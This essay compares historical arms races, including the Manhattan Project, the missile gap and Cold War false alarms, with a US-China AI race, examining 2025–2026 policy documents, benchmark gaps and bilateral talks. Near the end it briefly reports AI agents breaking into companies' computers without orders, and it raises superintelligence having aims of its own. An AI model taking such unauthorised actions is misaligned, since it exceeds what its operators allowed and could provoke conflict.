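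The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Germany still had excellent physicists, including Werner Heisenberg, and by 1940 it controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for reactors. The US Army set up the project in August 1942. It cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its height.

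By then the German army had given up on a bomb. It had concluded early in 1942 that nobody could build one in time to affect the war, and left the research to a small group of scientists whose experimental reactor never sustained a chain reaction. Allied investigators learned this in November 1944 from papers they captured in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat soon left the project because its original purpose had gone, but almost all his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

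After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Americans mistakenly feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. A US intelligence estimate of August 1958 judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the gap from photographs taken by U-2 spy planes, but he couldn't publish them without revealing the flights, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

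In September 1961, using better satellite photographs, American analysts cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25. Even that was probably too high. The Soviet Union seems to have had only about four operational ICBMs, at a time when the United States already had dozens.

Britain and Germany, by contrast, did race. From 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz persuaded the German parliament to pay for a large battle fleet. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made older battleships obsolete, and Germany began building ships of the same type. British ministers warned in March 1909 that Germany might have 17 by the spring of 1912, and the opposition feared at least 21. Britain ordered eight in a single year instead of the four it had planned. In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 29 and Germany 17.

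Officials therefore overestimated the rival in all three cases, including the one in which the rival was racing. Officials have also underestimated rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later the Central Intelligence Agency, which did not yet know about the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb.

A false belief about a rival can still justify a precaution. In 1942 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and letting Hitler have the only one would have been a disaster. What happened once the evidence improved is harder to defend. The Manhattan Project continued without a German rival, and the United States deployed 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles by 1967, years after the missile gap had vanished. By then each programme had new purposes and many supporters. So a government that starts racing because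 of a guess about its rival may not stop when the guess turns out to be wrong.

### How a mistaken race can become a real one

The Manhattan Project is a precedent for the worry that an American AI project could provoke a Chinese one. In an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz says the Manhattan Project caused the Soviet Union to develop its own bomb. This is partly right. The Soviet Union had a small project and spies at Los Alamos before Hiroshima, but Stalin turned the project into a crash programme only in August 1945. The American effort was aimed at Germany, but it sped up a race with the Soviet Union.

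The missile gap had a similar effect. Khrushchev's bluff helped cause an American build-up that left the Soviet Union further behind. He put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for that weakness. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs so quickly that by about 1970 it had more than the United States.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is also among the best evidence on the consequences of falling behind in an arms race. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the present to that period and thinks China may fear an American attack while it is behind in AI. China may then be tempted to act first, perhaps by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry. But the monopoly gave Washington less power than one might expect, since the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

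The Soviet Union, a large state at peace, survived being four years behind the United States in getting the atomic bomb, partly because the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. Ferguson stresses that President Truman's government was also unusually restrained. Japan suffered far more in August 1945, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It was already losing a war and had no way to retaliate.

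### When racing ended in deterrence or a treaty

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in "Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results" (1958) that an arms race can be a substitute for war, because a state that feels threatened can build weapons instead of fighting. He considered a race in the number of weapons more dangerous than a race in their quality, because when quality is improving, new technologies keep making older weapons less important and neither side has time to build a decisive lead in any one type.

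Competition in AI looks much more like a race in quality than in quantity, which makes Huntington's argument encouraging. But his argument depends on the other side being able to match each advance. If one advance in AI let the leader improve its systems faster than anyone could copy them, the usual reason to expect a race in quality to stay peaceful would no longer hold.

The nuclear arms race ended in agreements. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, and later treaties reduced them. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,300 now, though Ferguson notes that the number is rising again as China builds more. The naval rivalry among the victors of the First World War also ended in a treaty, signed in Washington in 1922, that fixed how many battleships each could keep. Advocates of speed can fairly cite the nuclear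 talks, because the Soviet Union took limits seriously only after it had built enough weapons to negotiate as an equal.

Ferguson draws the opposite lesson for AI. He agrees that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but he thinks China needs to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. The Soviet example does little to support this view. In 1946, when the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable, it rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, partly because the plan would have left the United States as the only country that knew how to make a bomb. China might see an offer to freeze AI at its present level in much the same way. Ferguson's proposal would be more likely to work if the United States also gave something up.

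### A computer's estimate of danger

In the late 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, built a computer model to estimate Soviet power relative to that of the United States. According to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model drew on about 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political information. It gave the United States a fixed score of 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a surprise attack with a score of 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

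The model was part of a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. In 1981 the KGB began ordering its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing to strike, such as lights burning late in defence ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that his colleagues didn't believe the alarming details they reported, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. Their reports then made Moscow more worried.

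RYAN supports the claim that fear of losing leads states to rely on machines. Soviet leaders feared another surprise like the German invasion of 1941, and they wanted a warning that didn't depend on one man's opinion. But the model was useful only if the United States would become more likely to attack as its lead grew, and no amount of data could test that assumption. A falling score could simply mean that the Soviet economy was doing badly. An AI adviser with far better information could make the same mistake if its designers built in the same assumption, or if it learned it from documents written by frightened officials.

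The programme was decision support, because the Politburo could ignore the KGB's reports. Historians disagree about how close the leadership came to acting on its fears in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. No evidence has emerged that a low score led anyone to order an attack.

### Perimeter and the people left in it

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them and cut their communications before they could order retaliation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), published with declassified documents, describes Perimeter, the system they developed in response in the 1980s. Perimeter could begin a retaliatory strike if certain conditions were met, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and a loss of contact with the leadership. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch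 special rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

Perimeter was therefore only partly automatic. The journalist David Hoffman reports in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet designers considered and rejected a version with no people in it. The officers in the bunker still had a choice, but they would have had little information beyond what the system gave them, and no superior to ask. That comes close to delegation as the term is defined for AI.

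Rendall and colleagues treat Perimeter as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think such systems might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, despite several governments' current assurances about human control. The United States also feared losing its leaders in a sudden strike, but it responded mainly by keeping command posts in aircraft and giving some commanders authority in advance. This fear seems to push states to delegate decisions, though not necessarily to machines.

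Perimeter may have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch on a false alarm. A leader who trusted it to retaliate after his death had less reason to fire at the first warning, because he could wait without losing the chance to respond. An automated system can therefore give people more time to decide as well as less. The system would have deterred an American strike better if Moscow had announced it instead of keeping it secret.

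### What officers did when the screens showed an attack

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 show how people respond when a warning system signals a missile attack. On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack from a test appeared on live screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) passed on an account that Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had written for President Carter. The screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have tracked them detected nothing. Officers began to notice such contradictions within about a minute.

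Brown wrote that they judged the warning false in under six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war, without him on board. It reassured Brown that people had overridden the computer, but the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

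A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same form as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still ordered the bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

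According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, the same screen showed 2,020 ICBMs six minutes after the first warning. Six minutes after that, a screen at the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 220 ICBMs that had supposedly already landed.

Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the alert, found that staff at all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the data showed different attacks at different posts. The alert still lasted more than half an hour. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because its crew was following the procedure for an emergency conference.

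NORAD spent the next three days trying to reproduce the fault, which recurred on 6 June. A software change meant to catch it failed, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Strategic Air Command's rules required this at any sign of an attack, even an ambiguous one, so officers had to act on the computer's warning even if they completely distrusted it. Afterwards the command changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer first had to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors.

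Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been nowhere near starting a nuclear war. They considered starting engines a sensible precaution, and an attack would have required many further steps, all under senior leaders' control. Scott Sagan, a political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, is less reassured, because the same fault during a crisis, or at the same time as a real Soviet missile test, might have led nervous officials to do much more. Soviet officers might also have noticed the American precautions and taken their own. When journalists asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction, an official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

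The Soviet officer who received the most dangerous alarm had the fewest ways to check it. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* recounts that on 26 September 1983, three weeks after the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, a satellite warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Petrov, the duty officer, dismissed the report as false, which the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) says was against his instructions.

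History Hit's *Stanislav Petrov* gives Petrov's reasons for not passing the warning on. Radar operators had seen nothing, and he had been trained to expect a huge first strike, not five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the satellites' false alarm. Nobody knows whether he prevented a war, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do if he had passed the warning on.

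Petrov's second reason was a theory about how Americans would attack, which happened to give the right answer. If the fault had shown 500 missiles instead of five, the same training would have led him to believe the warning. His first reason was sounder and resembled the Americans' method of comparing one source with another that couldn't have the same fault. An AI that combined data from every satellite and radar into a single confident assessment might be right more often, but officers couldn't make that comparison unless they could still see the separate sources.

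The American officers also had a lot of practice. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless signals, almost seven a day, as well as 147 about possible threats, so they knew what an ordinary false alarm looked like. But a president who consults an AI about a rival's intentions might face only one comparable crisis in a term.

### How far the comparison holds

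Governments would probably face much the same pressures with AI as they did in these cases. By the 1960s, submarine missiles left as little as three to seven minutes of warning, so the superpowers had to rely on computers. Each also worried that the other might suddenly gain the means to win. But AI differs from the earlier technologies in ways that weaken some of the lessons and strengthen others.

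Governments ran the Manhattan Project and the missile programmes and could have closed them, but private companies build most advanced AI and sell it to the public. American and Chinese companies might therefore push each other forward even if neither government was racing, and a president who learned that the other country had stopped could not simply cancel the work. However, companies have customers in many countries and more to lose from a war than a weapons laboratory does.

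An AI model is also easier to copy than a bomb. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design used on Nagasaki, which spies had supplied, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A country that stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it. A lead in AI could therefore be much shorter than the four-year lead the United States had with the atomic bomb.

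Satellites settled the question of the missile gap because missile launchers are large and stay in one place long enough to photograph. AI is much harder to count, so a mistaken belief about a rival's progress could last longer than the belief in a missile gap did.

The greatest difference between a nuclear bomb and AI is that a bomb has no aims of its own. Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they calculated that it could not. Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for superintelligence. In earlier arms races, the winning state could expect to control what it had built, so the history of those races may make racing look safer than it would be with AI.

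### What a few famous cases can establish

These cases show that a government can feel certain its rival is racing and be wrong, as in 1960. They also show that a state under threat doesn't always obey its machines, and that a race doesn't always end in war. But people remember these cases because they were dramatic, so the cases can't show how often governments misjudge their rivals. Many estimates that turned out to be roughly right are in archives that few people read.

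The false alarms have a worse problem, since nobody would have written their history if one had started a nuclear war. If each of the four serious alarms (in November 1979, on two days in June 1980, and in September 1983) had carried a 20% chance of war, the world would still have had about a 41% chance of avoiding war. At 1% each, the chance would have been 96%. Four good outcomes are plausible at either level of risk, so they are weak evidence about how safe it is to rely on officers to catch a machine's errors.

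Studies of many disputes can give different results depending on how the disputes are counted. In "Arms Races and Escalation" (1979), the political scientist Michael Wallace looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 that came with an arms race, but in only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted each world war once for every pair of countries in it. When Paul Diehl counted differently in 1983, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and most of the wars had begun without a mutual build-up.

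## What official documents and measured leads show about a US-China race

Anyone can read what the American and Chinese governments tell their own officials to do, and can compare the models that each country's companies release. This evidence is less conclusive than the satellite photographs that settled the missile gap, but it makes a good case that the two armed forces are racing each other to adopt AI. The case that China is racing to build superintelligence is much weaker.

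### From a Manhattan Project to "Winning the Race"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came closest to asking for a race to superintelligence. In November 2024 it urged Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The commission described AGI as AI that matches or beats people in every kind of thinking, which is close to most definitions of superintelligence. It also wanted long-term government contracts for AI and data-centre companies. Commissioner Jacob Helberg said that China was racing towards AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission's report contained no evidence for this.

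The commission can only advise. The closest program to its proposal is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and also compared to the Manhattan Project. It is meant to speed up scientific research with AI and has no mandate to build AGI.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". According to a passage of the plan that Arbel and Tokson quote, "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. An ecosystem here includes the chips, models and software that other people build on, so countries are partly competing for customers. A country could win that competition with the second-best models if they were cheap and easy to use.

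Most of the plan is about removing regulations and building data centres faster, but it also recommends investing in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and in better ways to control models. People who want to hurry alignment research and people who want to hurry deployment can therefore both fairly cite it.

### Inside the January memorandum

Pete Hegseth's memorandum of January 2026 is about adopting AI in the military. He writes that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" and that "therefore speed wins". He doesn't mention superintelligence or name China. He refers only to adversaries and says that the United States already leads them in putting AI to use. The memorandum is strong evidence of how the Department of War wants to behave. It gives almost no evidence of what any rival is doing, though its classified annexes may contain some.

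Several of its orders leave less time to check models. One main criterion Hegseth sets for choosing suppliers is the ability to field new models within 30 days of their public release. If a supplier needed three weeks to install a model on classified networks, officers would have nine days to test it there. He also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and tells them to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

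A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, including the department's own rules. One such rule, Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Hegseth doesn't mention the directive, and the board may never waive it, but the board appears to have the power to do so.

Hegseth orders his officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. He doesn't ask them to count errors. He wants future funding to depend mainly on the figures for use and effect, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. A commander who doubts a system therefore has a financial reason to use it anyway. This is one way an organisation could come to rely on AI without anyone deciding that it should.

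One of the seven flagship projects, Agent Network, is to develop agents for "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth doesn't explain which of those steps must still have an official's decision.

AI contracts also had to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. A company could then no longer forbid the armed forces to use its model for purposes such as autonomous weapons if the law allowed them. The Pentagon and Anthropic were already in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk even while its model Claude was supporting American operations in Iran.

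A respectable argument for these terms is that elected governments and courts, not companies, should decide what an army may do. But a supplier may refuse a use because it knows its model is unreliable for that purpose, so a contract that removes the supplier's veto also removes a safeguard, unless the department does the testing itself.

### What "imperfect alignment" might mean

People who quote Hegseth's line about imperfect alignment usually assume he means AI that doesn't fully do what people intend. Arbel and Tokson insert "between humans and AI" in brackets after the phrase. That reading is probably right, but elsewhere in the memorandum Hegseth uses "align" only in its ordinary office sense, as when he describes his order as aligned with the AI Action Plan and wants existing guidance to align with his directives. The line follows an instruction to measure adoption rates, so he could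 conceivably mean that units should start using AI before every office agrees on how.

Hegseth's remarks on "responsible AI" suggest another meaning of alignment. He bans models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and orders benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. An official worried about models that moralise will want less of the training that companies describe as alignment, while one worried about hidden aims will want more tests. Both could endorse Hegseth's sentence and still ask engineers for different things.

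The sentence is not enough by itself to prove that the Pentagon knowingly accepts misaligned AI, although it has become famous as proof of this. The surrounding orders are better evidence because, whatever Hegseth meant by alignment, they gave officials less time to find out how a model behaves and more reason to use it.

### Trump's statements in September

In September 2026, Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and singled out China as the main threat to an American victory, according to The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026). He then told the United Nations that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, hours before meeting President Xi Jinping at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Later that day, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility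 to keep AI under human control, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

Two days later Trump ruled out slowing down and said that the United States was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A country that far ahead could spend a few months on safety without losing first place. Trump could answer that the United States leads only because it has never slowed down, but then he would need to explain why a short delay would erase the whole lead.

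This evidence shows more clearly that the United States is racing than that China is. An official in Beijing could quote the American president as proof, whereas an official in Washington has to infer China's aims from more ambiguous texts.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump also wants American documents to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. American officials who speak of SI therefore mean AI in general, including models already in use. Their use of the term doesn't show whether the government is trying to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

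### What Beijing has published

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025. The policy document covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets adoption targets for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70% of the relevant users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also calls for better models, more computing power and better chips, but it sets no date for AGI and doesn't make superintelligence a goal.

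China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But a country can pursue that goal for decades without believing that whoever first crosses some threshold will dominate everyone else.

China's military texts are closer to Hegseth's. The 2019 defence white paper described war as increasingly reliant on information technology, with "intelligent warfare" on the horizon. At the Communist Party's 2022 congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. Chinese strategists write about "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI connects forces, interprets information and helps commanders decide. They regard it as the stage after mechanised warfare and warfare with networked computers.

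In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly says that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. The evidence from both sides therefore fits a race between armed forces to adopt AI, with each hoping to decide faster than the other. A commander on either side can point to the other's plans as a reason to shorten his own deliberations.

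It is harder to say how much of China's commercial progress reaches its army. Segal describes a comprehensive policy of "military-civil fusion" that speeds this transfer, and argues that the party sets long-term strategy and directs private companies towards its aims. He notes that the companies' interests don't always match the state's.

Two days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded. According to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, he said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would obstruct good global governance and serve nobody, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI. In those remarks, Guo did not offer to slow down or announce that China would speed up.

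Qi writes for the Global Times, a state newspaper, and the experts he quotes are blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, thought that American companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. Amodei had given him some reason to think so by demanding tighter controls on chips for China alongside his appeal. If the two countries are in a trust game, such suspicion could keep them racing even though both would prefer to stop.

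### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as the company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate aim. Alibaba was then investing at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud computing over three years. American companies make similar statements, and in both countries such ambitions help attract investors and staff.

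The state's own statements are less clear. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, told officials to attach importance to a kind of AI whose Chinese name translates as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". If the first translation is right, China's leaders endorsed the pursuit of AGI before the American commission did, but if the second is right, they were talking about chatbots, which had just become popular. In the same sentence, the Politburo told officials to guard against risks.

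China's chip purchases suggest that it is preparing for a long contest. The H200 is the most advanced chip that the American company Nvidia may sell to China under licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, as saying that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A government that expected superintelligence to determine its future within three years would presumably buy every useful chip it could get.

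Beijing still wants American chips, though. Roytburg lists looser export controls among Xi's main requests at the September summit. Xi may want better chips than the H200, or the freedom to buy American chips while Chinese factories catch up. Either motive is plausible whether or not China is racing to develop advanced AI.

A secret programme is also possible, since satellite images of data centres don't show what the computers are for. Even so, Rendall and colleagues' view that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence seems a fair reading of the public evidence. That view could become out of date as quickly as the view that the Soviet Union wasn't racing to build an atomic bomb would have in August 1945.

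### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, has compared models across many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models on hacking tasks, and Qi cites a comparison from Stanford University's AI Index. Segal gives figures for computing power. The results look inconsistent because they measure different things:

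| Comparison | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch: Chinese models behind American ones | January 2026 | 7 months on average since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch: open models behind closed ones | October 2025 | About 3 months on average |
| AI Security Institute, citing outside data: open models behind closed ones | December 2025 | 4 to 8 months |
| Stanford: best American model ahead of best Chinese model | 2026 | 2.7% |
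| Segal: share of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips | May 2025 | United States about 75%, China 15% |

An open model is one that anyone may download. Epoch measured how long open models took to match the score of the best closed model. That delay differs from China's lag behind the United States, because American companies also publish open models and Chinese companies keep some of theirs closed. Commentators sometimes treat the two as the same because the strongest open models have mostly been Chinese and the strongest closed ones American. If Alibaba stopped publishing its best models, the delay would grow even though China's models were no weaker.

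Epoch's comparison by country avoids that problem, and its average agrees with ChinaTalk's estimate of six or seven months. But the comparison covers only released models. If American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger than the comparison shows. Benchmarks may also overstate the ability of a model trained on a rival's answers, since it can learn to handle familiar kinds of questions without learning to do unfamiliar work as well.

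In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks a model could finish unaided, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months. On that trend, a model four months behind the leader could manage tasks about 70% as long as the leader's, and a model eight months behind could manage tasks half as long.

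The institute was comparing models released at different times and didn't set out to compare countries. Hacking is also only one skill, and China could be further behind in other skills, or less far behind. An eight-month gap might matter a great deal if only the stronger model could get an attacker through a particular defence, and hardly at all if both models could.

The US government has tested the national gap more directly. In September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared several American models with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that the best American one solved over 20% more software engineering and hacking tasks. The test covered no other Chinese company and is now more than a year old. The center is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls.

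The significance of Stanford's 2.7% figure depends on the scale. Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, rates the best models at around 1,500 points. A 2.7% lead on that scale would be about 40 points, enough for the leading model to win roughly 56% of the votes. That is a small advantage in casual conversation, and it doesn't show how the two models would compare on a week of difficult engineering.

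The American advantage in computing power is much larger, at five to one by Segal's figures. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cited in The Conversation, puts China's computing power at one-tenth of America's. These estimates can include only the hardware that researchers know about. Segal adds that the United States attracts the world's most talented AI researchers, but that China trains close to half of the top tier.

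Trump's figure of at least a year for the US lead is within the range that Epoch found but well above its average. An official who relied on Trump's figure could plan a six-month pause and expect to stay comfortably ahead. With a lead of Epoch's average length, the same pause would use up almost all of it if China kept up its pace.

All these figures concern the race to develop AI. They don't show whose intelligence analysts use AI better or which army can install a new model sooner, and that is the race Hegseth wants to win. His measurements of deployment speed might eventually give the Pentagon some idea of its own progress, but nobody outside China can collect equivalent figures for the People's Liberation Army.

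### Does talk of a race create one?

Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of an AI race can create a security dilemma. They say the race may be a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true because people act on it. They also argue that the word "race" misleads people by implying a finish line. In their view, the United States could make a lead last only by disabling its competitor.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge has made related arguments since at least 2018, when he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it encourages people to cut corners on safety and makes cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to AGI. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which he wrote with three colleagues, is about how technology companies influence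 the supposed race.

AI companies can benefit from warning about a race with China. Arbel and Tokson describe advertisements and lobbyists that used competition with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. They think a race also gives developers a convenient excuse for neglecting safety. These incentives are a good reason to check the companies' claims about China, but they don't show that the claims are false.

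The dates support only part of the argument about self-fulfilling talk, because American actions seem to have affected Chinese policy more than American slogans did. Premier Li Qiang announced AI Plus in March 2024, eight months before the American commission called for its Manhattan Project and 16 months before the AI Action Plan, so neither can have caused it. Chips are a better example. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, China put more effort into making its own, although it had wanted to do so since at least 2015.

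The usual reply to Arbel, Tokson and Ó hÉigeartaigh is that China's advances are real whatever anyone calls them. Qi quotes JPMorgan, which found that Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came close to the best American models in the summer of 2026 and cost much less to run. On this view, it matters little whether Beijing has officially joined a race, because a planner in Washington has to consider what a rival could do with such models and can't assume that the rival's aims will stay modest.

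Some of those advances may have come from American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use for training. According to Fudan University, the White House made a similar allegation in a memorandum about "industrial-scale campaigns," mainly from China, to copy American models. ChinaTalk argues that, to the extent China depends on copying, slowing American progress would also slow China's.

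Arbel and Tokson's case is weakest if AI can rapidly improve itself. They recognise that such a system might turn a short lead into a lasting one, but they expect diminishing returns, shortages of hardware and electricity, and competitors who soon reach the same stage. If they are wrong, the race would have something close to a finish line, and a country able to cross it would pose a threat even if its government had never talked about a race.

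### What has come of the US-China dialogue

The two governments were talking about AI before Trump returned to office. Fudan University traces their dialogue to the two presidents' November 2023 meeting in San Francisco, which led to talks between officials in Geneva the following May. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

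Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold talks between their governments on AI. In September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg contrasts this quiet diplomacy with Trump's public rejection of guardrails in the same week.

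After the summit in Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for reporting incidents and hold another exchange in November. The White House called the dialogue the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while China's State Council called it the China-US AI Dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

In a speech before the next summit, Bessent said the US and China would use their AI dialogue to try to prevent misunderstandings, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and keep "human judgment firmly in command" (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also said the two sides should have no illusions about their differences over AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

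A few days later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions and that people should always be involved. This goes further than the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese account, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of armed forces.

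TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. If an officer had four minutes to sign an order he couldn't check, his signature would still count as human involvement under Bessent's wording. The understanding may therefore keep people formally in charge while allowing almost any degree of reliance on AI.

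Liao, the Atlantic Council analyst, wants the United States and China to specify in advance which decisions must remain with people, because commanders under wartime pressure may otherwise come to depend on AI recommendations. He thinks both sides still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

The incident channel could be more useful, because it doesn't require either side to inspect the other. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese computers without orders, as agents have already broken into companies' computers, Washington could tell Beijing before it decided how to respond. But Beijing would have to answer the call and believe the explanation. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

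Back in Washington, Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI because it "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition and that American companies must keep their lead.

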